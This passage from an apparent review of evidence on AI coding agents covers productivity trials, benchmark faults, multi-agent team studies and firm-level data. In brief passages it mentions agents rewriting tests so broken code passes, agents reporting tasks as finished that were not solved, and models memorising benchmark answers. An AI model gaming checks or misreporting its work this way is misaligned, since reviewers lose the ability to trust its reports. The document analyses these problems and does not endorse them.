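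With the agent, beginners wrote code as accurate as stronger programmers' code, but they understood it less well. A correct pull request is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its submitter can explain or repair the code. The students noticed that they understood less and still preferred the agent. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' model, in which a worker gains from delegating even when she checks little. However, students working for course credit had less reason to care about the code than an employee would.

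The person who reviews work from a ticket-triggered agent team may know even less about the change, because she did not write the request. But reviewers have always read other people's code, and experienced ones rely on their knowledge of the surrounding system. The greater danger would be that they lose this knowledge after a year or two of delegating. Balepur and colleagues tested students for about two hours, which is too short to show whether this happens.

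Balepur and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI that completed the task hindered people from learning a new skill. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Fan cautions that such experiments cover narrow groups and that results vary widely with how the AI interacts with the learner. An AI that gives hints may have a different effect from one that supplies the answer. Fan concludes that existing measurements cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

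*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment that found no penalty when other developers later changed code that people had written with AI. The result may not carry over to delegated agents, because code that an agent writes with little human involvement might be harder to maintain.

### Why the results differ

The table shows each productivity result as the change in work done in the same time. This conversion assumes that working hours and task size stayed the same. The wide intervals above still apply.

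| Trial | AI tool | Code | Who chose the tasks? | Change in work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | A new program | Researchers | +126% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | The company's own | Ordinary work | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Projects they knew well | Developers | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | Tools from late 2025 | Their own projects | Developers, who withheld some | +22% |
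| METR, new developers | Tools from late 2025 | Their own projects | Developers, who withheld some | +4% |
| Chen and colleagues | OpenHands instead of Copilot, 2025 | Existing projects or new scripts | Researchers | +140% correct solutions |

Better tools probably explain part of the change between METR's two trials, but they cannot explain all the differences in the table, since the oldest tool has one of the largest gains. The comparison between the METR trials is also weak. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, for a third of the pay, and the two trials' intervals overlap slightly.

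How much an agent helps seems to depend on how well the developer already knows the code. Someone who has worked on a project for five years can often make a change faster than she can explain it. An agent saves more time for someone who would first have to find the right file. One of Chen and colleagues' participants, for example, added a feature to a large plotting library without knowing how its code was organised. In both Copilot studies, less experienced developers also appeared to gain more. None of the trials varied familiarity at random, though, so its effect is plausible but has not been measured.

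The choice of task can bias the result for or against AI. Researchers tend to set short, self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, which suit AI. Developers who choose their own tasks bring realistic ones, but may leave out those where AI helps most.

The choice of outcome measure can also affect the result. The number of pull requests can increase because people split the same work into smaller pieces, which is why Becker and colleagues had developers define every task before the coin flip. Time per task can also mislead. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests and documents they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If they used the time saved to write better tests, the trial would record no gain.

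### What a trial of ticket-triggered teams would need

In all of these trials, a person started the work and chose how to use the tool, so none tested a team of agents that starts work from tickets. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that few studies examine even a team of agents directed by one person. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomised field experiments have compared having AI with not having it. A company that already delegates tickets to agents by hand instead needs to compare starting those agents by hand with having a rule start them automatically.

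The simplest design would randomise tickets. When someone files a ticket that meets the rule, the orchestrator would either start the agents at once or leave the ticket for a developer, who could still delegate it to the agents. The company would measure the time from filing to release, the minutes people spent on the ticket and the faults that appeared in the following months. It would have to count tickets that the agents failed to finish, since leaving them out would make the automatic trigger look better than it is. Developers would find it harder to withhold tasks than in METR's trial, because many tickets come from other people.

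However, both groups of tickets would share the same reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can read 12 pull requests a day, and the team normally produces 6. If the trigger adds another 18, half of the pull requests from each group will still be waiting at the end of the first day. Comparing the two groups would show no difference in waiting time, even though the trigger had caused the whole delay.

A company could avoid this by randomising whole teams, or by switching each team's trigger on and off for several weeks at a time in a random order. Any follow-up tickets that agents file would count towards the period that produced them. These designs require many more teams or a long trial. Even with thousands of developers, Cui and colleagues' estimate had a confidence interval 40 percentage points wide, so a firm with ten teams could detect only a very large effect.

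The trial could also compare one agent with several, each started either by a person or by a rule, to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the team. The researchers could test whether people can still review the results by planting known errors, such as a reversed tax calculation, in a random sample of pull requests and counting how many the reviewers catch before merging.

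## Laboratory tests: agents given tickets, alone and in teams

In the trials with human developers, someone could always correct the agent's work or discard it. In a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, the agent works alone and nobody corrects its result. This resembles a single run by a delegated agent, or one within a ticket-triggered agent team, except that researchers have chosen the tickets and tried to exclude unsolvable ones.

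### How a ticket becomes a test

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem comes from an issue that the developers of one of 12 public Python projects had already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change, which is checked with two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second already passes on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

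If the invoice complaint became a SWE-bench problem, a hidden test would check for a total of 216. An agent that hadn't been given the tax rule could repair the code sensibly and still fail, so its score would understate its skill.

OpenAI tried to remove problems like this in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-benchVerified. AI companies then routinely reported the share of these 500 that each new model solved when they announced it.

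That share depends on more than the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it changed the token limits, the test environments and the program around the model.

### What OpenAI's audits found

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. Other tests covered extra bugs that the original developers had fixed in the same pull request.

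The second fault was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original fixes exactly when given a short hint. OpenAI found similar signs in every leading model it tested.

High scores on this benchmark are therefore hard to interpret. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 per cent in April 2026, or about 470 problems. Without the 82 faulty problems, only 418 remain, so the model must have passed about 50 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required, but we can't tell which from the score.

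OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

Some of these faults lower scores, because an overly strict test rejects good work, and others raise them, because a test that checks too little accepts an incomplete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model can score 80 per cent only if some of the broken tasks accept its solutions. A rise this large probably still reflects better agents, but a gap of a few points between two models is very weak evidence that one is better.

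### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it disturbs something that no test covers. To measure how much this matters, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

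The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate, for example, would score 50 per cent.

After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The average gap between the two scores was 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

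The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to the review as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of mergeable work. It also favored them, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR had removed leftover debugging files. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue, but OpenAI's audit suggests that there may be more among the harder problems.

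Newer benchmarks are meant to score what maintainers look for. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode with maintainers of public projects. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, one maintainer compares it to being graded by a tech lead instead of an automatic test server. AI Beat (2026) reports that FrontierCode checks whether an agent's own tests fail on broken code and whether the change touches only the files it needs to. The first check would catch an agent that had rewritten a test to accept 220.

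When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4 per cent, and scored 51.8 per cent on a wider set of 150. By September, Anthropic was reporting 54.4 per cent for Opus 5.5 on the main set of a revised version, according to CodeSOTA. The figures don't establish a trend, because the task sets differ and Anthropic measured its own model.

A maintainer's approval does not prove that a change works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 agent-written changes that public projects had merged as speed improvements. Only 18 delivered what they claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

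### Why unattended work needs more than a 50 per cent chance

Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as the length of task it succeeds at half the time. They measure length by how long each task takes a person, then plot the agent's success rate against that time to find the 50% point. METR estimated this length twice in its merge study, once judging success by the hidden tests and once by the maintainers' decisions.

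| Model | Task length at 50% success, judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

These lengths are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. The models are also from 2024 and 2025. The size of the gap between the two columns is more dependable than the lengths themselves.

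A developer who watches the agent can accept a 50 per cent chance of success, because she sees the failure and takes over. That rate is too low for a team that starts agents from tickets. Even if 80 per cent of changes are right, a team that receives 20 finished changes a day gets four wrong ones, and the pull requests don't show which four.

The task length at 80 per cent success is much shorter than at 50. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by the 50 per cent length, T₅₀, and the length at any other success rate p is:

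length at p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

With a T₅₀ of 50 minutes (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), the agent could complete 80 per cent of 16-minute tasks, 95 per cent of tasks just under 4 minutes long, and 99 per cent of tasks about 43 seconds long.

METR instead fits a curve in which each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by a fixed amount. The gap between the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 50 and 80 per cent of the time then depends on how steep the curve is. If doubling the task from 50 to 100 minutes lowers success only from 50 to 40 per cent, the curve is shallow, and the agent reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of less than 5 minutes. A company can therefore learn little from the 50 per cent figure alone about which tickets it can safely leave to agents.

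Success on one attempt also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a benchmark that now runs every model three times and reports both pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once, and pass^3, the share solved all three times. If an agent has a 70 per cent chance on every attempt at every task, pass@3 is 97 per cent and pass^3 is 34 per cent. If it always solves 70 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest, both are 70 per cent.

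A company needs to know which of these two cases applies. In the first, it can run the agent three times and keep the best result, if a test or a person can identify it. In the second, more attempts don't help, just as they don't when the tax rule is missing.

An agent's report that it has finished is a poor guide to whether it has solved the task. Jarmak presents results from 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved the task only 44 per cent of the time. If that model's runs had been tickets and it had moved each one to "Human Review", more than half of the work reaching the reviewer would have been wrong. Symphony would not have retried the failed runs, because they appeared to succeed.

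### Ways of arranging several agents

One response to unreliable agents is to use more of them. In the simplest arrangement, each agent attempts the task, or a separate part of it, without seeing the others' work. In another, a lead agent divides the task, hands the parts to workers and combines the results. In a third, one agent writes the code and another reviews it, as in the invoice example.

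A lead agent keeps communication manageable. If 17 agents can all talk to each other, there are 136 pairs to keep consistent, but a lead with 16 workers has only 16 links. The drawback is that everything the workers learn has to pass through short reports to the lead.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The best team did 80.8 per cent better than the single agent on financial analysis, where the agents could divide the work cleanly. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent.

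Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than 45 per cent of the tasks alone. By the researchers' measure, teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, because nothing caught one agent's mistake before it reached the final result. In teams with a central coordinator, the figure was 4.4 times.

Only two of the six benchmarks involved software, and the most extreme results came from the others. The researchers' model explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back. The 45 per cent figure is best read as a general tendency, not as a threshold for a particular company.

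Kim and colleagues also cite Cemri and colleagues' MAST taxonomy, which lists 14 ways teams of agents fail. Its agreement score is 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The list helps to diagnose a failed run, but it can't show whether a single agent would have done better.

### One agent against a team on current models

Two later studies assigned whole programs instead of tickets, since a large program gives a team more work to divide. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave OpenAI's Codex 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo supplies a written specification. ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program to be rebuilt, without its source code, so the agent can check its version against the original. The agent worked alone in one condition and could start up to 20 subagents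 in the other. The score was the share of hidden tests passed.

| Model and benchmark | One agent | With subagents | Average cost, one agent | Average cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

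All costs are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Teams cost about three times as much as a single agent and scored between 1 and 5 points higher, with more than half of the largest gain coming from one program. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a company that tries both arrangements once on one project will learn almost nothing about which works better. Subagents did not save time on ProgramBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, both arrangements took about 40 minutes.

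A single agent matched or beat the team at equal cost. With $3 to spend on each ProgramBench task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6 per cent of the tests, while the team had not yet produced a working program. This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, who also held computing budgets equal.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to teams. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, a lead agent with four or five workers running the same model clearly beat a single agent, but cost three to seven times as much. The teams also took longer, 1.4 to 3.8 times as long with GPT-5.6 Sol.

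The two studies also differ on where teams help most. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. Part of this difference may come from how the single agents were run. In Samway and colleagues' study, they ran at medium reasoning effort and used only about 20 tool calls per task, compared with 44 to 140 for a team, so some of the teams' gain may come from doing more work.

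To test that possibility, Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent a short extra instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code. On hard tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the average score by 6.7 points and cost 50 per cent more. Subagents raised it by 8.8 points but nearly quadrupled the cost. On a database tool called atlas, the score was 47 per cent for one agent, 75 with the instruction and 77 with subagents. The instruction did not help the two newer models much.

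### Where extra agents are worth paying for

Samway and colleagues also varied which part of the work the lead agent delegated. A lead that used workers only for exploring the original program and planning, and wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost.

Workers that only gather information can also be cheaper models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as lead and the much cheaper Luna as planners, the team kept 47.5 per cent of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. When Luna wrote the code instead, the team scored below a single Sol agent. Using Luna as the reviewer left the score about the same, so companies may not be able to make a writer reliable by adding a cheap checker.

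Planning was valuable here because the agents had to discover what the program did. On a smaller benchmark that supplies the layout of the code and the tests, writing code was the most useful job to delegate. Extra agents seem to help most with whatever is holding up the task, which on many tickets is a missing fact about the business.

When Samway and colleagues let any agent message any other, scores for the two stronger models did not change, and Luna's fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points. In the best-instructed Sol teams, 84 per cent of the messages went to the lead, which would have received each worker's report anyway. These results give some support to the claim in the subtitle of the 2026 benchmark CooperBench, *Why Coding Agents Cannot Be Your Teammates Yet*.

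### How teams break each other's code

In Samway and colleagues' tests, the worker agents rarely edited the same file because the lead agent had instructions to give them independent tasks. The harder problem is code that fits together badly even when no two agents have edited the same lines.

Lyu and colleagues found this when agents built an interpreter for the Lua language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed. Each agent on the team had done its own job, but 69 of those tests needed the libraries to use a part of the core that no agent had been asked to provide.

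In another run, a team was rebuilding a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. The main agent added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line in the language. The agent then ran 27 checks of its own, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the fault. In 14 of the 15 cases where a team broke shared code like this, the agent had tested its edit without trying an input that the edit now rejected. Single agents made the same kind of mistake, but their mistakes caused fewer tests to fail.

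A team that starts agents from tickets has less protection against conflicting changes, because no lead divides the tickets. Suppose any two open tickets have a 5 per cent chance of needing changes to the same function, and the pairs are independent. The chance of no clash is then 86 per cent for three tickets, which make three pairs, and falls to about 10 per cent for ten tickets, which make 45. Agents can resolve many such conflicts when they merge, but duplicated work is still wasted, and two fixes that both pass their tests may contradict each other.

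### A C compiler and other large demonstrations

The best-known large demonstration comes from Anthropic. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the C language. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, the compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a version of the Linux operating system's core that starts up.

The compiler demonstration shows that a team of agents can produce a very large working program. It is weaker evidence about ordinary company software, because the agents could check their compiler against GCC, an existing compiler developed over decades. Agents building a billing system would have no finished version to check their invoice totals against. The demonstration also didn't compare the team with a single agent, so it leaves open whether one agent could have done the job for less money.

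Lyu and colleagues' longest runs do include that comparison. On delta, a tool for displaying differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked for 20 hours and cost $260. A team worked for 8.5 hours, cost $1,201 and finished 16 points higher. It was already ahead when its cost reached $260. On the compiler described earlier, the team finished 20 points lower than the single agent.

The researchers required the main agent to give every subagent its own files, a precise scope and a way to test its part. In a control on delta, a single agent with the same instructions about dividing and testing the work closed at most a quarter of the gap. The team still had a real advantage, but this evidence comes from one program, with one run for each arrangement.

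### What better models may change

METR's merge study is the result most likely to be out of date. The newest model it tested is from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems.

The advantage of teams may also be shrinking, because newer agents check their own work for longer, but the tests cover too few tasks and their results vary too much between runs to be sure. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the ten hard tasks in Lyu and colleagues' random sample, the median gain rose over the same three models, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 4.7 points from subagents on ten ProgramBench tasks, at about three times the cost, and nothing on ten NL2Repo tasks.

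Other limits come from the work itself and will probably remain as models change. A typical ticket contains little work to divide among a team. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and splitting so small a change among several agents saves almost no time and means somebody has to check that the parts fit together. For ordinary tickets, it makes more sense to give each one to a single agent and run several tickets in parallel, as Symphony does by default.

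Extra agents might still be worth paying for before the writing starts. On the invoice ticket, a few cheap agents could search old tickets, documents and past decisions for the tax rule and pass what they found to one strong agent. Samway and colleagues' results make this plausible, but their agents could find the answer to any question about a program's behaviour by exploring the program, whereas a company's records may not contain the tax rule.

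## Data from working developers and firms

Laboratory tests leave out the people who choose, review and release the work. Two large studies from 2026 include them. One covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and the other 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output. Both studies mostly observe prompted assistance and delegated agents. Neither assigned AI tools at random, so the researchers had to estimate what the same developers would have produced without them.

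### Comparing developers with others from the year before

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use. They dated each developer's adoption of autocomplete from the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when subscriptions offered only autocomplete. For Claude Code, they used the developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file, and for asynchronous agents, the first pull request by Copilot's agent or Codex.

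The researchers used an event study, which tracks each developer's output week by week before and after adoption. People often take up a tool at the start of a busy period, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same day or in the same week one year earlier, and who never visibly adopted any of the tools. Among the candidates, they chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

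Suppose an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 18, a rise of 80 per cent, while her match went from 10 to 9 a year earlier, a fall of 10 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference, 90 percentage points.

A match from the same year could have been using AI in private, which would have hidden part of the tool's effect. But with matches from a year earlier, anything else that changed between the two years also counts as an effect of the tool. Matching also doesn't remove self-selection. A developer may install Claude Code because she is about to start a large project, while her match had no such plan. The two groups' output moved in parallel before adoption, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it would have continued to do so without the tool.

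### From lines of code to releases

The table shows the estimated change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. For comparison, it includes Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software with everything it needs to run.

| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum of the three | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
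| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% | +12% |

Demirer and colleagues report cumulative gains in commits of about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent once synchronous agents are added, and 180 per cent with asynchronous agents as well. They got these figures by adding up separate estimates for different people, in 2022 and 2025. They did not follow anyone from using no AI to using all three kinds of tool.

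The best-known comparison is between a 180 per cent increase in commits and an increase of only 30 per cent in releases. The commit figure includes the effect of asynchronous agents, but the release figure does not, because the researchers could not separate these agents' contribution to releases. Without them, the increase in commits is about 145 per cent, still much larger than the increase in releases.

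The way the study counts releases adds further doubt. For each week, the researchers took the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks and counted how many issued a release. Someone who contributes to more projects will tend to score higher even if no project releases more often. With synchronous agents, developers worked on 26 per cent more projects and the release count rose by 20 per cent, so the wider spread of work could explain the whole increase. The increase also varied by tool, from 29 per cent among Claude Code users to almost nothing among users of Codex or GitHub's synchronous agent.

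The elasticity of substitution of 0.25 in the economics section comes from the autocomplete column alone, because autocomplete helps directly at only one layer. The researchers put the 228 per cent rise in code into their model and searched for the values of σ and θ that best reproduced the other five gains. How quickly the gains shrink overall determines θ, and how much of the loss falls on the first layer determines σ.

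The formula fits best with a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. These values give gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent, compared with measured gains of 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent. If the formula is right, unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.4 per cent, barely more than the 9.1 per cent it gives for autocomplete, so tools that only write code faster can add almost nothing more to releases.

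Under this model, if synchronous agents only wrote code, their 741 per cent rise in code would have led to 58 per cent more files. The measured rise in files was 187 per cent, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that agents also help directly with the later layers.

### What remains after the placebo tests

To see how much of these gains came from busy periods, Demirer and colleagues ran placebo tests, applying the same method to tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid plan, made 14 per cent more commits in the long run, but the standard error was 11 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. For Docker, the rise was 23 per cent. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat the figure as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109 per cent for synchronous agents leaves an 86 per cent gain in commits.

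The same subtraction leaves a much smaller gain in releases. For synchronous agents, the gain falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the two estimates are independent, so it could also be zero.

Autocomplete looks weaker still, because Docker adopters had larger increases in files, pull requests and releases than autocomplete adopters, and nearly as large an increase in lines of code. The elasticity therefore comes from a pattern that partly appears without AI. It may reflect how GitHub activity grows when people start something new as much as how code and human effort combine.

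Subtracting Docker's figure may remove too much, though. Some of the people who adopted Docker in 2025 probably used AI as well, so the figure would include part of AI's effect. Cui and colleagues' randomised trials also provide independent evidence that autocomplete helps. They found 26 per cent more pull requests, with a wide range of uncertainty that includes the 11 per cent here.

### Why a busy developer should expect less

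The percentages give every developer equal weight, regardless of how much code they write. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 per cent, but their total commits rise by only 11 per cent.

The least active developers gained most. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and 62 per cent in the most active quarter. Demirer and colleagues also checked this by measuring the gain in numbers of commits before converting it to a percentage. By this measure, the most active tenth made 12 per cent more commits and opened 9 per cent more pull requests, and their releases did not increase.

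Public activity is an imperfect guide to how much someone programs, since a full-time developer may do nearly all her work in private repositories. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers' method found only 24 per cent of the people who used an asynchronous agent that month, because the others used it only on private code.

### More apps, but no more use

If developers produce more software, some of it should reach the public, so Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline to 42,000 a month in January 2025, recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions grew from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, although that growth began before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop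 software, had no such increase.

Total use of the new products did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. These totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps reach almost nobody. However, the number of apps that find a small audience can rise even as their share falls. If new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some of the extra apps may therefore be useful to a few people.

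The researchers cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have no extra time to try them. Most company software never appears in an app store. Correcting an invoice calculation would help customers who had paid too much, but it would not increase any of these counts.

### A company told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers private company code, which the GitHub study largely misses. Its data come from a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses, and include 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The firm paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limits on use.

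The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. The increase was slightly larger on the company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests per engineer and includes inactive engineers. The firm reached its target, but that does not show that AI caused the whole rise.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while a colleague whose AI use hasn't changed goes from 20 to 24. The first developer's output rose by a factor of 1.5 and the colleague's by 1.2. The estimate for AI is 1.5/1.2, or a gain of 25 per cent. If the announcement made everyone open more pull requests, the division cancels out that shared increase.

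The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months. If the benefit keeps growing after adoption, comparing new adopters with earlier ones can hide it. For example, a developer who adopts in January might go from 20 to 24 pull requests while a colleague who adopted months earlier goes from 30 to 36 as she gets better at using the tool. Both rise by a fifth, so the comparison makes AI appear to have no effect, although it helped both. Stricter versions of the method compare new adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted.

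The estimated average gain after adoption depends a good deal on the method. It was 42 per cent in the simplest model, 22 per cent in one that compares developers within the same calendar month, and 14 and 18 per cent in the two stricter methods. Neither of the last two results was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows with use, but they accept that the size of the effect is uncertain.

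In the preferred statistical model, output rises by about 12 per cent when a developer starts using AI. The gain grows as she uses it more, reaching 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by a factor of 2.09 in total, which leaves a factor of 1.43 for everything else that affected the whole company, possibly including better AI models.

Self-selection is a problem here too. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so He and colleagues compared changes in output instead of levels. The growth in output with heavier use is harder to interpret, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code quickly. High output could therefore cause heavy use as well as result from it.

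The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers but differed sharply by the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. Newer repositories also use more modern languages and tools, so age may not be the cause. It is still plausible that unwritten rules and interconnected code limit the gain in older repositories, and the result fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in large, long-running projects.

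As output grew, average spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Even if AI produced all 23 of the extra pull requests a month, each cost about $37 in Claude Code use, not counting people's time.

### More work, or just more pull requests?

A count tends to become less reliable once people have to meet a target for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A developer who needs more pull requests could split the invoice fix into three, for the calculation, the test and the documentation, which would triple her count without changing the correction the customer gets.

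He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. The increase in pull requests also went beyond easy chores. At the level of AI use in April 2026, their model gives 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many for all kinds. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase.

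AI often writes more lines for the same result, so longer pull requests do not prove that more work was done. The large rise in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because the researchers had no data from the issue tracker and could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. If an agent introduces the wrong tax calculation in one pull request and corrects it in another, the company counts two pull requests, but its customers are no better off.

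### What happened to review

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. According to He and colleagues, the company coped mainly by automating more of the review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests where the reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a program reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
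| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though they reviewed a smaller percentage of them. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the company had about 310 at the end. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

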